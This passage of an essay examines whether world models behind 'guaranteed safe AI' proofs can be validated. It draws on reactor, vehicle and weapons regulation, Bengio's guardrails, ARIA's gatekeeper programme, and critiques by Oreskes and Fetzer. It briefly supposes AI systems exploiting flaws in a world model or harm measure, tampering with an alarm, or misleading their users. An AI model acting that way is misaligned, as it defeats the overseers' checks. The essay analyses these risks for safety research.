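If 5% of cases exceed the limit, the chance that none of 58 independent, randomly chosen runs exceeds it is 5.1%. With 59 runs, the chance is 4.8%. If none of 59 runs exceeds the limit, we can therefore have 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases are within it.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the temperature's distribution or the number of uncertain inputs, so a model needs 59 runs whether it has 5 uncertain inputs or 500. According to Mendizábal Sanz, the German company GRS brought the method into reactor analysis, where it soon displaced techniques that used a fast approximation of the slow program. Regulators then began to require a stated level of confidence as well as a stated probability.

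Having three numerical limits complicates this slightly. A reactor that exceeds each limit in a different 4% of cases would meet a 95% requirement for each limit separately, but it would exceed one of the limits in 12% of cases. Mendizábal Sanz therefore divides each result by its limit and keeps only the largest ratio. If that ratio is below 1 in all 59 runs, the engineers have the same 95/95 assurance about all three limits together. A safety specification for an AI system would probably contain many clauses, and the same correction would apply.

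The engineers may also accept one run over the limit if they make 93 runs, or two if they make 124, but they have to choose the number of runs in advance. If they make 59 runs and add 34 more whenever exactly one is over the limit, a reactor exactly on the borderline has a 7.5% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5%. A reviewer who sees only the final 93 runs could not detect this, so the regulator needs to see the plan beforehand, even when the criterion is purely numerical.

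Some engineers find Wilks' formula wasteful. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a standard bell curve, whose 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With 59 runs, the formula gave 2.313, about 41% too high. *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method*, by researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, compared the formula with a full Monte Carlo calculation of a large pipe break and found that it reliably bounded the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The findings are compatible because a method that nearly always overestimates can give a reliable upper bound but a poor estimate. Mendizábal Sanz thinks a regulator may welcome the extra caution.

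The 95% criterion means that the limit might be exceeded in up to one pipe break in twenty, which is tolerable partly because such a break is very unlikely. An AI system that faces hazardous situations every day would need a much stricter figure. Showing 99.9% with the same confidence would take 2,995 clean runs instead of 59.

### What the runs leave out

The 59 runs cover uncertainty about the inputs and do not cover errors in the structure of the model. Mendizábal Sanz writes the relation between the two as

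Y_true = M(X, C) + D(X)

where M is the model, X its inputs, C its calibration parameters, and D the *model bias*, the difference between what the model calculates and what would really happen. Random sampling explores X and C. Every run uses the same M, so if M leaves something out, all 59 runs leave it out, and 59 million runs would too.

An engineer could draw the tank's inflow at random from a careful set of measurements and find no overflow in 59 simulated fillings. If the model omits a second pipe that somebody connected last year, the result is worthless, however many fillings the engineer simulates. A formal proof has the same limitation. It covers every input the model allows, so it removes the sampling uncertainty that Wilks's method only reduces, but it does not change D. An upper bound on the probability of a violation would likewise apply only to M.

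The distributions for the inputs are also assumptions. Suppose the engineer knows only that the inflow is between 0.5 and 1.02 litres per second, and the tank overflows above 1. If the engineer treats every value in that range as equally likely, the tank overflows in 3.8% of cases and meets the 95% requirement. It fails if the engineer uses the worst value in the range instead, even though nothing new has been learned about the pipe. Mendizábal Sanz reports that experts disagree about whether to use probabilities when information is this poor, and points out that a uniform distribution contains far more information than a range alone. The US rule avoids this problem for the most important unknown, the size of the break, by requiring the operator to search for the worst size rather than average over all sizes.

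The evidence for M itself therefore has to come from somewhere else. Boyack and colleagues' method was the first to combine best estimates with quantified uncertainty, and the NRC extended it to other kinds of accident in Regulatory Guide 1.203. A Federal Register notice (2006) describes the guide as a set of practices and principles for developers of such methods. Developers begin with the purpose of the analysis and the quantities that matter, such as the peak cladding temperature. Experts then list the physical processes in the accident and rank them by their effect on those quantities. Next, the developers gather results from separate-effects tests, which isolate one process, such as the flow of heat from a hot rod into steam, and integral tests, which run a whole accident in a scaled-down plant. They have to work out whether results from the small plant apply to the full-sized one. After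 these steps, they assemble the model, compare its parts with the separate-effects tests and the whole with the integral tests, and decide whether it is adequate. Under the NRC's instructions for reviewing such models, staff apply the same review whether an operator wants to amend an old licence or a designer wants approval for a new reactor.

The experts should notice the second pipe when they rank the processes, but this depends on their thinking of it. If they leave a process off the list, no sample size can make up for the omission.

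Mendizábal Sanz shows how the experiments and the licensing calculation would have to fit together. For a pessimistic method, one needs three facts to conclude that the real reactor would stay under the limit:

- The calculated temperature for the plant is under the limit.
- In a similar accident at a test facility, the calculated temperature was higher than the measured one.
- The method errs in the same direction for the plant as for the test facility.

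For a best-estimate method, the first two become statistical. With 95% confidence in each, the combined confidence is at least 95 + 95 − 100 = 90%, because either could be wrong. The third still has no numerical confidence level. An analyst can make it more plausible by adding a penalty to the plant calculation and leaving it out of the test facility calculation, but must choose the size of the penalty by judgement. Mendizábal Sanz adds that nuclear engineers have seldom validated their methods as a whole, as distinct from the programs inside them. The 95/95 figure in a licence application is therefore much better defined than the rest of the argument.

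The limits also depend on models. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), the limits on temperature and oxidation were surrogates for the regulators' real concern, which was whether coolant could still reach the core. NRC research later found that the cladding might turn brittle at a lower combination of temperature and absorbed oxygen than the rule allows. The regulation still contained the limits of 2200 °F and 17% in July 2026. An operator could therefore show with a perfect simulation that a reactor meets both limits and still end up with brittle cladding. In guaranteed safe AI, the corresponding mistake would be in the safety specification, and neither a better world model nor a longer proof would correct it.

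The NRC's draft rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let an operator make some changes to calculation methods without the prior review now required, provided that it runs an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. A new section, 10 CFR 50.221, would set the credibility requirements for modelling and simulation. Nuclear News, in *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), dates the proposal to 1 July. It was apparently not yet final in late October, when Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order. The NRC describes the proposal as a shift from fixed requirements to structured processes, which would bring the agency closer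 to the approach of the FDA and NASA. Operators could adopt better models sooner, but the NRC would no longer see some of the changes before operators relied on them.

### Simulated and physical tests of automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles, unlike reactor operators, can run as many physical tests as they can pay for, but they can't cover every dangerous situation that traffic might produce. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, therefore allows simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. Like the graded schemes, it takes account of how much depends on the simulation and how bad an error would be. The manufacturer describes the tools and their limits, verifies the code, validates the results against physical tests and characterises the remaining uncertainty.

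To compare the simulator with physical tests, the manufacturer runs the same scenarios in both, chooses which quantities to measure, and sets a tolerance for how far they may differ. Suppose another car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle, and the gap between them shrinks to 6 metres on the track but 6.6 metres in the simulator. This 10% error would pass a tolerance of 15%. Now suppose that in a harder case, too dangerous to try on the track, the simulator predicts a smallest gap of half a metre. If it again overstated the gap by 0.6 metres, the cars would actually collide. The tolerance that was adequate for the first case would be useless for the second, unless the manufacturer had chosen it with the harder case in mind.

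This may be one reason why the EU regulation sets no fixed limit like 2200 °F. The manufacturer proposes how far simulated results may differ from physical ones, and the approval authority, with the technical service that does the testing, judges whether that is good enough. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to show what the simulation tool is for, that it is valid for the scenario in question and that its results correlate with physical tests, but gives no figure for the correlation. The UN's later guidelines on automated driving systems, written in 2024 to prepare for broader rules, also rely on a documented assessment of credibility and set no universal tolerance.

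As with the rib plate, agreeing on the tolerance beforehand would not show that it is strict enough. Reactor regulators could at least start from the temperature at which a particular metal fails, but traffic has no comparable single quantity.

### Margins for weapons without full tests

After the United States stopped full nuclear explosive tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories could no longer confirm by experiment that an ageing warhead would still work, so they developed a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. For each critical stage of the explosion, they estimate the margin M, which is the difference between the predicted performance and the minimum needed for the next stage to work. They also estimate the uncertainty U in that margin. M/U must be greater than 1, and preferably much greater.

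In an invented example, a stage needs an output of at least 100 units and the model predicts 130, so the margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 20, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.5. Someone then points out that the model crudely treats an effect that could shift the output by another 15 units. If the analysts add the two uncertainties directly, the total uncertainty is 35, the ratio falls to 0.86 and the stage fails. If they treat the two as independent and take the square root of the sum of squares, the total is 25, the ratio is 1.2 and the stage passes. The predicted output is 130 in both cases, so the verdict depends on how the analysts believe the errors combine.

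Unlike the 59 runs, this method lets analysts explicitly include doubts about the model's structure in U, but they still have to think of each doubt and estimate its size. The weapons laboratories can check their estimates against records from about a thousand earlier explosions, which show how wrong their models have been. No comparable archive exists for the catastrophic failures that a proof about an advanced AI system is supposed to rule out. A developer could calculate a margin from the world model, but most of U would have to come from expert judgement.

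## The view that the proof should carry the model's uncertainty

The weapons laboratories calculate a margin first and then compare it with their uncertainty. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI would put the uncertainty into the world model before the proof begins. Designers who knew less about the pipe could then prove only a weaker claim about the tank, perhaps that it overflows in at most 1% of weeks rather than that it never overflows. Dalrymple and colleagues argued for this approach in 2024, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Sanjit Seshia, who works on formal proofs about AI systems.

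The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system and its surroundings that matters for the safety specification. Where feasible, the model should also err on the side of caution. It may leave out everything else, and its predictions need not be precise.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table applies their levels to the water tank.

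| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | A controller trained on old filling logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next gauge reading |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models that scientists have proposed | A program that proposes models of the pipe, and that engineers test by seeing how much weight it gives to textbook hydraulics |
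| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The designers' equations, after another engineer has checked every line |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | A limit on the flow, derived from fluid mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The program shuts the valve whenever the reading is above 90" |

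The authors class some approaches as guaranteed safe AI, some as borderline and some as failures. Level 0 can't meet their definition because it provides neither a model nor a claim that holds without one. Level 1 fits badly with their wish for a model that people can understand and audit. Every method they suggest for building a world model is at level 2 or above, so level 2 seems to be the practical minimum.

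One of these methods is to have language models write probabilistic programs, programs that include random choices and so describe a range of outcomes. The authors place these programs at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They place models that engineers write by hand, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because few hand-written models come with a formal proof from physical laws, and by the authors' own definitions a model that has only been audited belongs at level 3.

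Level 5 is the safest but also the narrowest, since a claim that holds in every possible world can't depend on how water behaves. The authors therefore expect real systems to mix levels, for example by using rigorous models of the sensors and weaker models of social behaviour.

None of the six definitions requires anyone to compare the model's predictions with measurements. An expert audit resembles one of the FDA's eight categories of evidence, the scientific plausibility of the assumptions, but it is not validation. The authors name predictive accuracy as a main challenge for models that AI systems write, but a developer could still truthfully report a level 3 model of the tank without anyone having measured the pipe.

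### Three ways to put doubt inside a proof

Suppose that the engineers have three theories about the supply pipe. They give a weight of 90% to the theory that it never delivers more than 1 litre per second, in which case the tank cannot overflow. They give 8% to a faulty pressure regulator, which would cause an overflow in 60% of weeks, and 2% to a damaged main, which would cause one every week. If the world model is a *distribution over models*, the verifier averages the risk:

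0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.068

The verifier can then prove that the chance of an overflow in a given week is 6.8% under these theories and weights. If an inspector rules out the damaged main, this better evidence lets the verifier prove a stronger theorem, which puts the chance at 4.9%, even though the tank and controller haven't changed.

The weights are themselves claims about the world, and the engineers may have no good grounds for them. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, to which nobody can assign a single probability. For such cases the world model can be a *set of models*. Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function

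m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of world states, A the system's possible actions and O the possible observations. Δ stands for probability distributions over what happens next, and P for sets of such distributions. An ordinary probabilistic model is the special case in which each set has one member. Otherwise the verifier has to consider every member, and a cautious regulator would look at the worst. If the weight on the damaged main could be anything from 2% to 10%, at the expense of the sound pipe, the worst case is 0.048 + 0.10, or 14.8%. If the engineers can't defend any weights at all, the damaged main alone decides and the bound is 100%.

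*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme, explains that probabilities alone are not enough because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure. An engineer who supplies one anyway can change the verdict, as happened with the tank and its 95% requirement when all inflows were assumed to be equally likely.

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a third method, *nondeterminism*. The world model lists the ways a person might behave, without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to cover them all. They suggest this because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and they remark that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

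For example, the tank's model might allow a bystander to pour in up to 5 litres in total, at any time. The designers could then prove the tank safe by lowering the threshold for opening the valve from 90 litres to 85. If the model allowed the bystander to pour in any amount, they couldn't prove the tank safe, because no controller of the inlet valve could prevent an overflow. Similarly, if the model of a chatbot's users allowed any reaction to any answer, no useful chatbot could be proved safe. To get a useful theorem, somebody has to rule out some of the things people might do, and that takes evidence about people.

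### Sound abstraction

A world model can be much cruder than reality and still support a valid proof, as long as it leaves out nothing that could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a model a *sound abstraction*, which is a more exact name for a sound over-approximation. Let f be the real dynamics, which take each real state to its possible successors, and let g be the model's dynamics, which do the same for the model's coarser states. Let a be the relation that gives each real state its coarse description. The model is sound if

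f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

with each side read from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and we then describe the result. On the right, we describe the starting state and then let the model take a step. Every result on the left must also appear on the right. The paper states this for probabilities. If we consider only what is possible, the condition becomes a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)) for every real state x.

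Suppose the model of the tank records only whether the level is low (up to 80 litres), middle (above 80 and up to 90), high (above 90 and up to 100) or over the top. The controller opens the valve at 90 litres or below, at most 10 litres enter in a cycle, and nobody draws water off. The model has three rules:

- A low tank stays low or becomes middle.
- A middle tank stays middle or becomes high.
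- A high tank stays high.

A real tank that holds 85 litres and gains 7 goes from middle to high, which the model allows. No rule leads to an overflow, so a tank that starts at a low level never overflows. The model also allows some steps that can't happen, such as a jump from 3 litres to the middle band in a single cycle, but these don't invalidate the proof. If the pipe delivers 1.5 litres per second, however, a tank with 88 litres can reach 103. No rule allows a middle tank to overflow, so the abstraction is unsound.

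We can prove that an abstraction is sound only if f is a mathematical object. At level 4, f comes from the laws of physics, which the authors consider accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate. They would also require the specification to keep the system within those conditions. The verifier would then establish applicability partly by proof, whereas a reviewer of a medical device has to judge it.

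The authors acknowledge two difficulties with this approach. It requires an immense amount of computation, and the laws of physics don't determine everything that matters. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, and the flow into the tank depends on the width of the pipe and the pressure in the main. Somebody has to measure these, so a level 4 model still needs validation.

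### Bengio's most cautious plausible theory

The engineers made up the weights for their three theories, but Bengio has worked on obtaining such weights from data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The others might outvote that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true risk cannot exceed it.

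In practice some theories are more plausible than others. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a theory τ after seeing data D is proportional to its weight beforehand multiplied by the probability that it gave to the data. Bengio and colleagues choose the theory for which

(weight of τ given D) × (probability of harm under τ)

is greatest. They prove that, after enough independent observations from the same source, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under this cautious theory.

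For the tank, the product is 0 for the sound pipe, 0.048 for the faulty regulator and 0.02 for the damaged main. The regulator theory has the largest product, so the estimated risk is 60%. A *guardrail*, a check that blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold, would block the filling if the threshold were 10%. A guardrail that used the average risk of 6.8% would allow it at the same threshold. But if the main is damaged, even 60% is too low. The theorem guarantees that such errors will eventually stop, but it doesn't specify how much data that takes.

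Observations are rarely independent, because a system's own actions affect what it sees. For this case the researchers rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk under any theory they keep. With α = 0.05, the engineers keep the sound pipe and the faulty regulator, and the bound is 60%. With α = 0.01 they also keep the damaged main, and the bound is 100%. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's weight before any data came in. In a realistic problem nobody knows that weight, so someone has to choose α by judgement.

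Bengio and colleagues tested how the choice of α affects their guardrails, using a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes and ends the game if it pays out too much. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so α would have to be below about 0.00005 to give 95% confidence of covering the true one. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and explosions were rare but the player won little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

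The method can also guard against a faulty record of harm. As long as an overflow alarm works, no amount of data can distinguish "the tank overflowed" from "the alarm recorded an overflow". If α is small enough, both theories stay on the list, and a system could treat tampering with the alarm as a kind of harm and avoid it. But both of the paper's main bounds hold only if the true theory had some weight from the start, so the guarantee does not apply if nobody listed the second pipe. Updating the weights is also calibration in the engineers' sense, so a regulator would want other data for validation.

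The latest form of the proposal is Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, the Predictor, that learns to estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given a fixed body of data. Its training data distinguish "a plumber wrote that the pipe is sound" from "the pipe is sound", so that it learns to estimate the truth instead of imitating what people write. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which is meant to keep the Predictor from developing preferences about what happens. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

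Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause harm despite the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far they fall short of the training goal. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor from training would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that both numbers are small. They expect dangerous Predictors to be rare because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and training doesn't directly reward those errors.

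Unlike the 2024 bounds, this theorem addresses whether training might produce a Predictor that misleads its users. It doesn't show that an honest Predictor would be right about the world. The paper defines safety relative to the ideal conclusion from the data, and says that its theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. It also excludes harm from honest mistakes due to missing data, which would include the forgotten second pipe. The new guardrail is also less cautious in one respect, because it relies on an estimate of the average, with a margin for approximation error. For the tank, it would start from 6.8% rather than 60%.

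### Whether the world is too complex

Critics object that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. The first reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that an unreliable model yields only a weak guarantee. For example, if the model might be wrong at each step, the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows.

This works only for the doubts that the modellers have written down. The forgotten pipe is in none of their theories, so it belongs to D, the bias that Mendizábal Sanz separates from uncertainty about the inputs. The approach also gives engineers an incentive to leave doubts out if safety authorities compare only the theorems. An engineer who considers only the sound pipe can prove that the tank never overflows, while a colleague who adds the regulator and the main arrives at 6.8%.

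The authors also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But causing harm may take much less knowledge than ruling it out. A saboteur who wants to flood the room only has to know that water keeps coming while the valve is open, whereas the designers have to know the most the pipe can ever deliver. The saboteur can also watch the tank and adjust the plan. And even if a dangerous AI system did contain an accurate model, people might be unable to read or audit it.

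Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which is easiest to see in ordinary testing. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only if traffic stays the same. The authors point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. A test report can easily omit the assumption that traffic won't change, but a world model would have to include some description of the other drivers.

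This shows that the alternatives also need evidence about the world, but it doesn't show that anyone has enough evidence for a proof. The authors add that if sufficiently accurate models are impossible, presumably nobody can ensure that a system is safe. A critic could agree and conclude that the system should stay switched off.

Designers can also rely on the model for a shorter time, since it is much easier to predict how a pipe will behave over the next hour than over the next ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it is approved again. They would also monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong.

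### ARIA's gatekeeper plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, backed an attempt to build such a system with £59 million. Dalrymple, who directed the programme, planned a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would allow another AI system to act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the task and its surroundings, and a safety specification. One specification might limit the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Other AI models would train the controller and search for a proof that it met the specification, and a simple program would check the proof. A backup controller would take over whenever the main one could not be shown to be safe.

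Teams of people would audit the world model, which would serve as the "root of trust" for the whole certification. The modelling language therefore had to be one that people could understand and a verifier could use. The plan aimed at levels 2 to 4.

Auditors can miss flaws in a model. Dalrymple warned that even a fully transparent model of crime, for instance, could contain bias in its structure or parameters that would be hard to see. Under the plan, teams working on applications would supplement the audits by collecting data and designing tests of the models' predictions.

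The programme chose applications in fields that scientists already understood reasonably well, where they could measure what mattered and small differences in the starting conditions would not make the predictions unreliable. Suitable applications included balancing an electricity grid and managing a supply chain. A regulator could reasonably hope to validate a world model in such fields. A successful demonstration would have provided much less evidence about an AI system that gives advice to millions of people.

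### The change of course

ARIA had intended to award £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part of the plan, but it stopped the selection in late 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said the agency would probably have chosen none of the applicants. AI models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help.

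ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems, according to *Safeguarded AI*, its page on the programme. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as director. Under the new thesis, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, the £18 million goes to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs, with first applications in cybersecurity. Ammann gives both a technical reason for the change and a political one, which is that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

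World models for software, such as the one in the earlier code translation case, are comparatively small and can usually leave out how people react to advice or how diseases spread. Their assumptions can still fail, though. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally proved systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and says that a separate team will attack each system. These attacks are a form of validation, because if one succeeds although the proof is valid, either an assumption was false or the specification left something out.

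Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, the thesis suggests that proofs may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. Such a proof could show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, but the model might still be wrong about the epidemic.

### What is left when proofs are cheap

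AI has greatly reduced the work of writing software, and Ammann expects it to do the same for proofs. Ammann cites an April 2026 result from the research group Epoch AI, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People can't review code as fast as AI can write it, so Ammann wants AI systems to supply a proof with each program, which a small trusted checker would accept or reject.

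Formally proved software had already withstood sustained attacks in a US defence research programme, even on a manned helicopter. But the work of writing proofs grew too quickly as systems got larger. If AI removes that obstacle, most of the remaining work will be on the specification and the world model. Suppose an engineer needs four weeks to prove the tank safe and one week to survey the pipe. If an AI system writes the proof in an hour, the survey goes from a fifth of the work to nearly all of it. Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. A regulator would also need a reason to believe that a proof is about the system actually in use.

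Errors in the world model could become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm may work well in normal conditions but fail once a capable AI system optimises against it. The same should be true of a world model. Suppose a developer has an AI system generate 10,000 controllers and, from those that pass the proof, keeps the one that stores the most water. If the model understates the flow, the chosen controller will probably fill the tank to a level that is safe only in the model.

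A regulator could ask for many proofs instead of one. An AI system could repeat the proof for pipe limits of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 litres per second and higher until the proof failed. For a controller that opens the valve only at 84 litres or below, the proof would work up to 1.6 litres per second. The regulator would then need evidence only that the real pipe never delivers more than that. This method helps only with quantities that somebody has thought to vary.

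## The view that models of open systems cannot be validated

Repeating a proof for higher and higher flows helps only with quantities that somebody has thought to vary, and sceptics doubt that anybody can list every quantity that matters. The best-known version of this doubt comes from the earth sciences, where Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can validate a computer model of a natural system. They had noticed that scientists were especially ready to call a model validated when public policy was at stake, as in the work on a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

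### Many models fit the same data

The argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as mathematics, the definitions fix every component and nothing from outside can interfere. In an open system, something the description leaves out can always make a difference. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a writer who promises to stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete. Finding the writer at home would not have shown that it was raining either, since the writer might also work at home on a sunny day. Similarly, a model may match every observation and still be wrong, because a different model could match them too.

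Suppose the water tank has a leak of unknown size, and the gauge shows the level rising by 0.5 litres per second while the valve is open. In one model, 0.6 litres flow in each second and 0.1 leak out, while in another, 1.2 flow in and 0.7 leak out. Both models fit every filling log perfectly. If sediment then blocks the leak, the first model predicts that a tank at 90 litres will reach 96 before the next reading, and the second predicts that it will reach 102 and overflow. More logs of the same kind would not help the engineers choose between the two models.

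Oreskes and colleagues warn that two errors in a model can cancel out without anyone noticing. Earth scientists are especially prone to this problem because they usually know the effects, such as water levels in wells, better than the causes, such as how easily water moves through the rock. They therefore infer the causes from the effects.

The usual defence is to calibrate the model on one day's log and test it on the next day's. But Oreskes and colleagues report that the model typically does poorly on the test, and that modellers then adjust it again. The second log has then become calibration data too, so the engineer needs a third to test the adjusted model.

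Oreskes and colleagues still think models can be useful. In their view, observations can *confirm* a model to some degree, and more numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. They would describe the fit as good, fair or poor, and they expect the modeller to show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence ends.

Much of this is close to what regulators now ask for. NASA defines validation as a matter of degree, and the FDA assesses a model for one stated use. Oreskes and colleagues attacked more ambitious definitions, such as the US Department of Energy's, under which validation meant determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The dispute is therefore partly about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) found that some writers on ecological models called validation essential, others called it impossible, and others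 held that a model can only be shown to be invalid. Babuška and Oden (2006), engineers who are more optimistic than Oreskes and colleagues, also find validation the harder part. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, they consider verification achievable with a high degree of confidence but call validation the major bottleneck.

The larger disagreement is over what models are for. Oreskes and colleagues value them mainly for exploring "what if" questions, showing where more data would help and challenging existing beliefs. They advise scientists to be suspicious if anyone asks them to use a model to validate a predetermined result. A developer who builds a world model to obtain a proof certificate is in much the same position as someone who makes that request.

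### From the program to the machine

Philosophers had already raised a related doubt about formal proofs of computer programs. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. The people assessing the warning did not believe it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

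Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, sees no reason to think that a formal proof of the warning program would have prevented the false alarm. The program corresponds to a model, which corresponds more or less to the world, and a proof covers only the first relation. If the designers leave the moon out of the model, a program that fits the model perfectly can still mistake the moon for missiles. Smith considers "proof of correctness" a misleading name and prefers "relative consistency", because the proof shows only that the program agrees with a specification, and people can make mistakes in either.

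For example, suppose a programmer specifies that a program should take a number C and find two numbers whose product is C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. The programmer changes the specification to exclude 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both versions meet their specifications. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, thinks such mistakes are the main danger. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

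Smith adds that simulations have the same weakness as proofs, because a simulated attack based on the same model would also leave out the moon. Only experience in real conditions tests the relation between the model and the world, and nobody wants to test a nuclear defence system that way. In 1985 Smith knew of no theory of that relation. The frameworks for medical devices and reactors do not supply one either, but they give rules for collecting evidence about the relation case by case.

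Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that even the relation between a program and the computer running it cannot be proved. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, which people can learn about only from experience. Fetzer concluded that formal proof could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of how a program performs.

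Many computer scientists were outraged. The more thoughtful replies accepted that there was a gap but disputed how much it mattered. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, pointed out that all applied mathematics has this limitation. Models of computers are better than most, because people build computers and understand how they work. Barwise thought it far harder to model a computer's surroundings and users. Modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user, because a good model of her might have to include her beliefs about the program and how quickly she can move a mouse.

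Fetzer's main target was a claim by the computer scientist Tony Hoare that one can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out in a letter to Barwise's column that Hoare had included the words "in any given environment", which Barwise had left out. Fetzer had criticised the passage without mentioning the omission. With those words, Hoare's claim looks much more like the claims made in guaranteed safe AI, where every conclusion is relative to a world model.

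Fetzer later took a moderate position. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he accepted formal proof as one method among several and argued that the more serious a mistake would be, the more testing is needed. One might rely on a proof alone for a video game, but not for radiation therapy. V&V 40 later applied much the same principle to simulations.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defends formal proof and thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. Engineers still test seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of all its functions. They test code the proof takes for granted, configurations it does not cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what people intended. Paulson also explains why testing cannot replace the proof. An experienced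 motorist can learn a good deal from a short drive about how a car will behave on a steep hill, whereas a computer system can resemble a car that drives beautifully but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

### Dickson's objections to guaranteed safe AI

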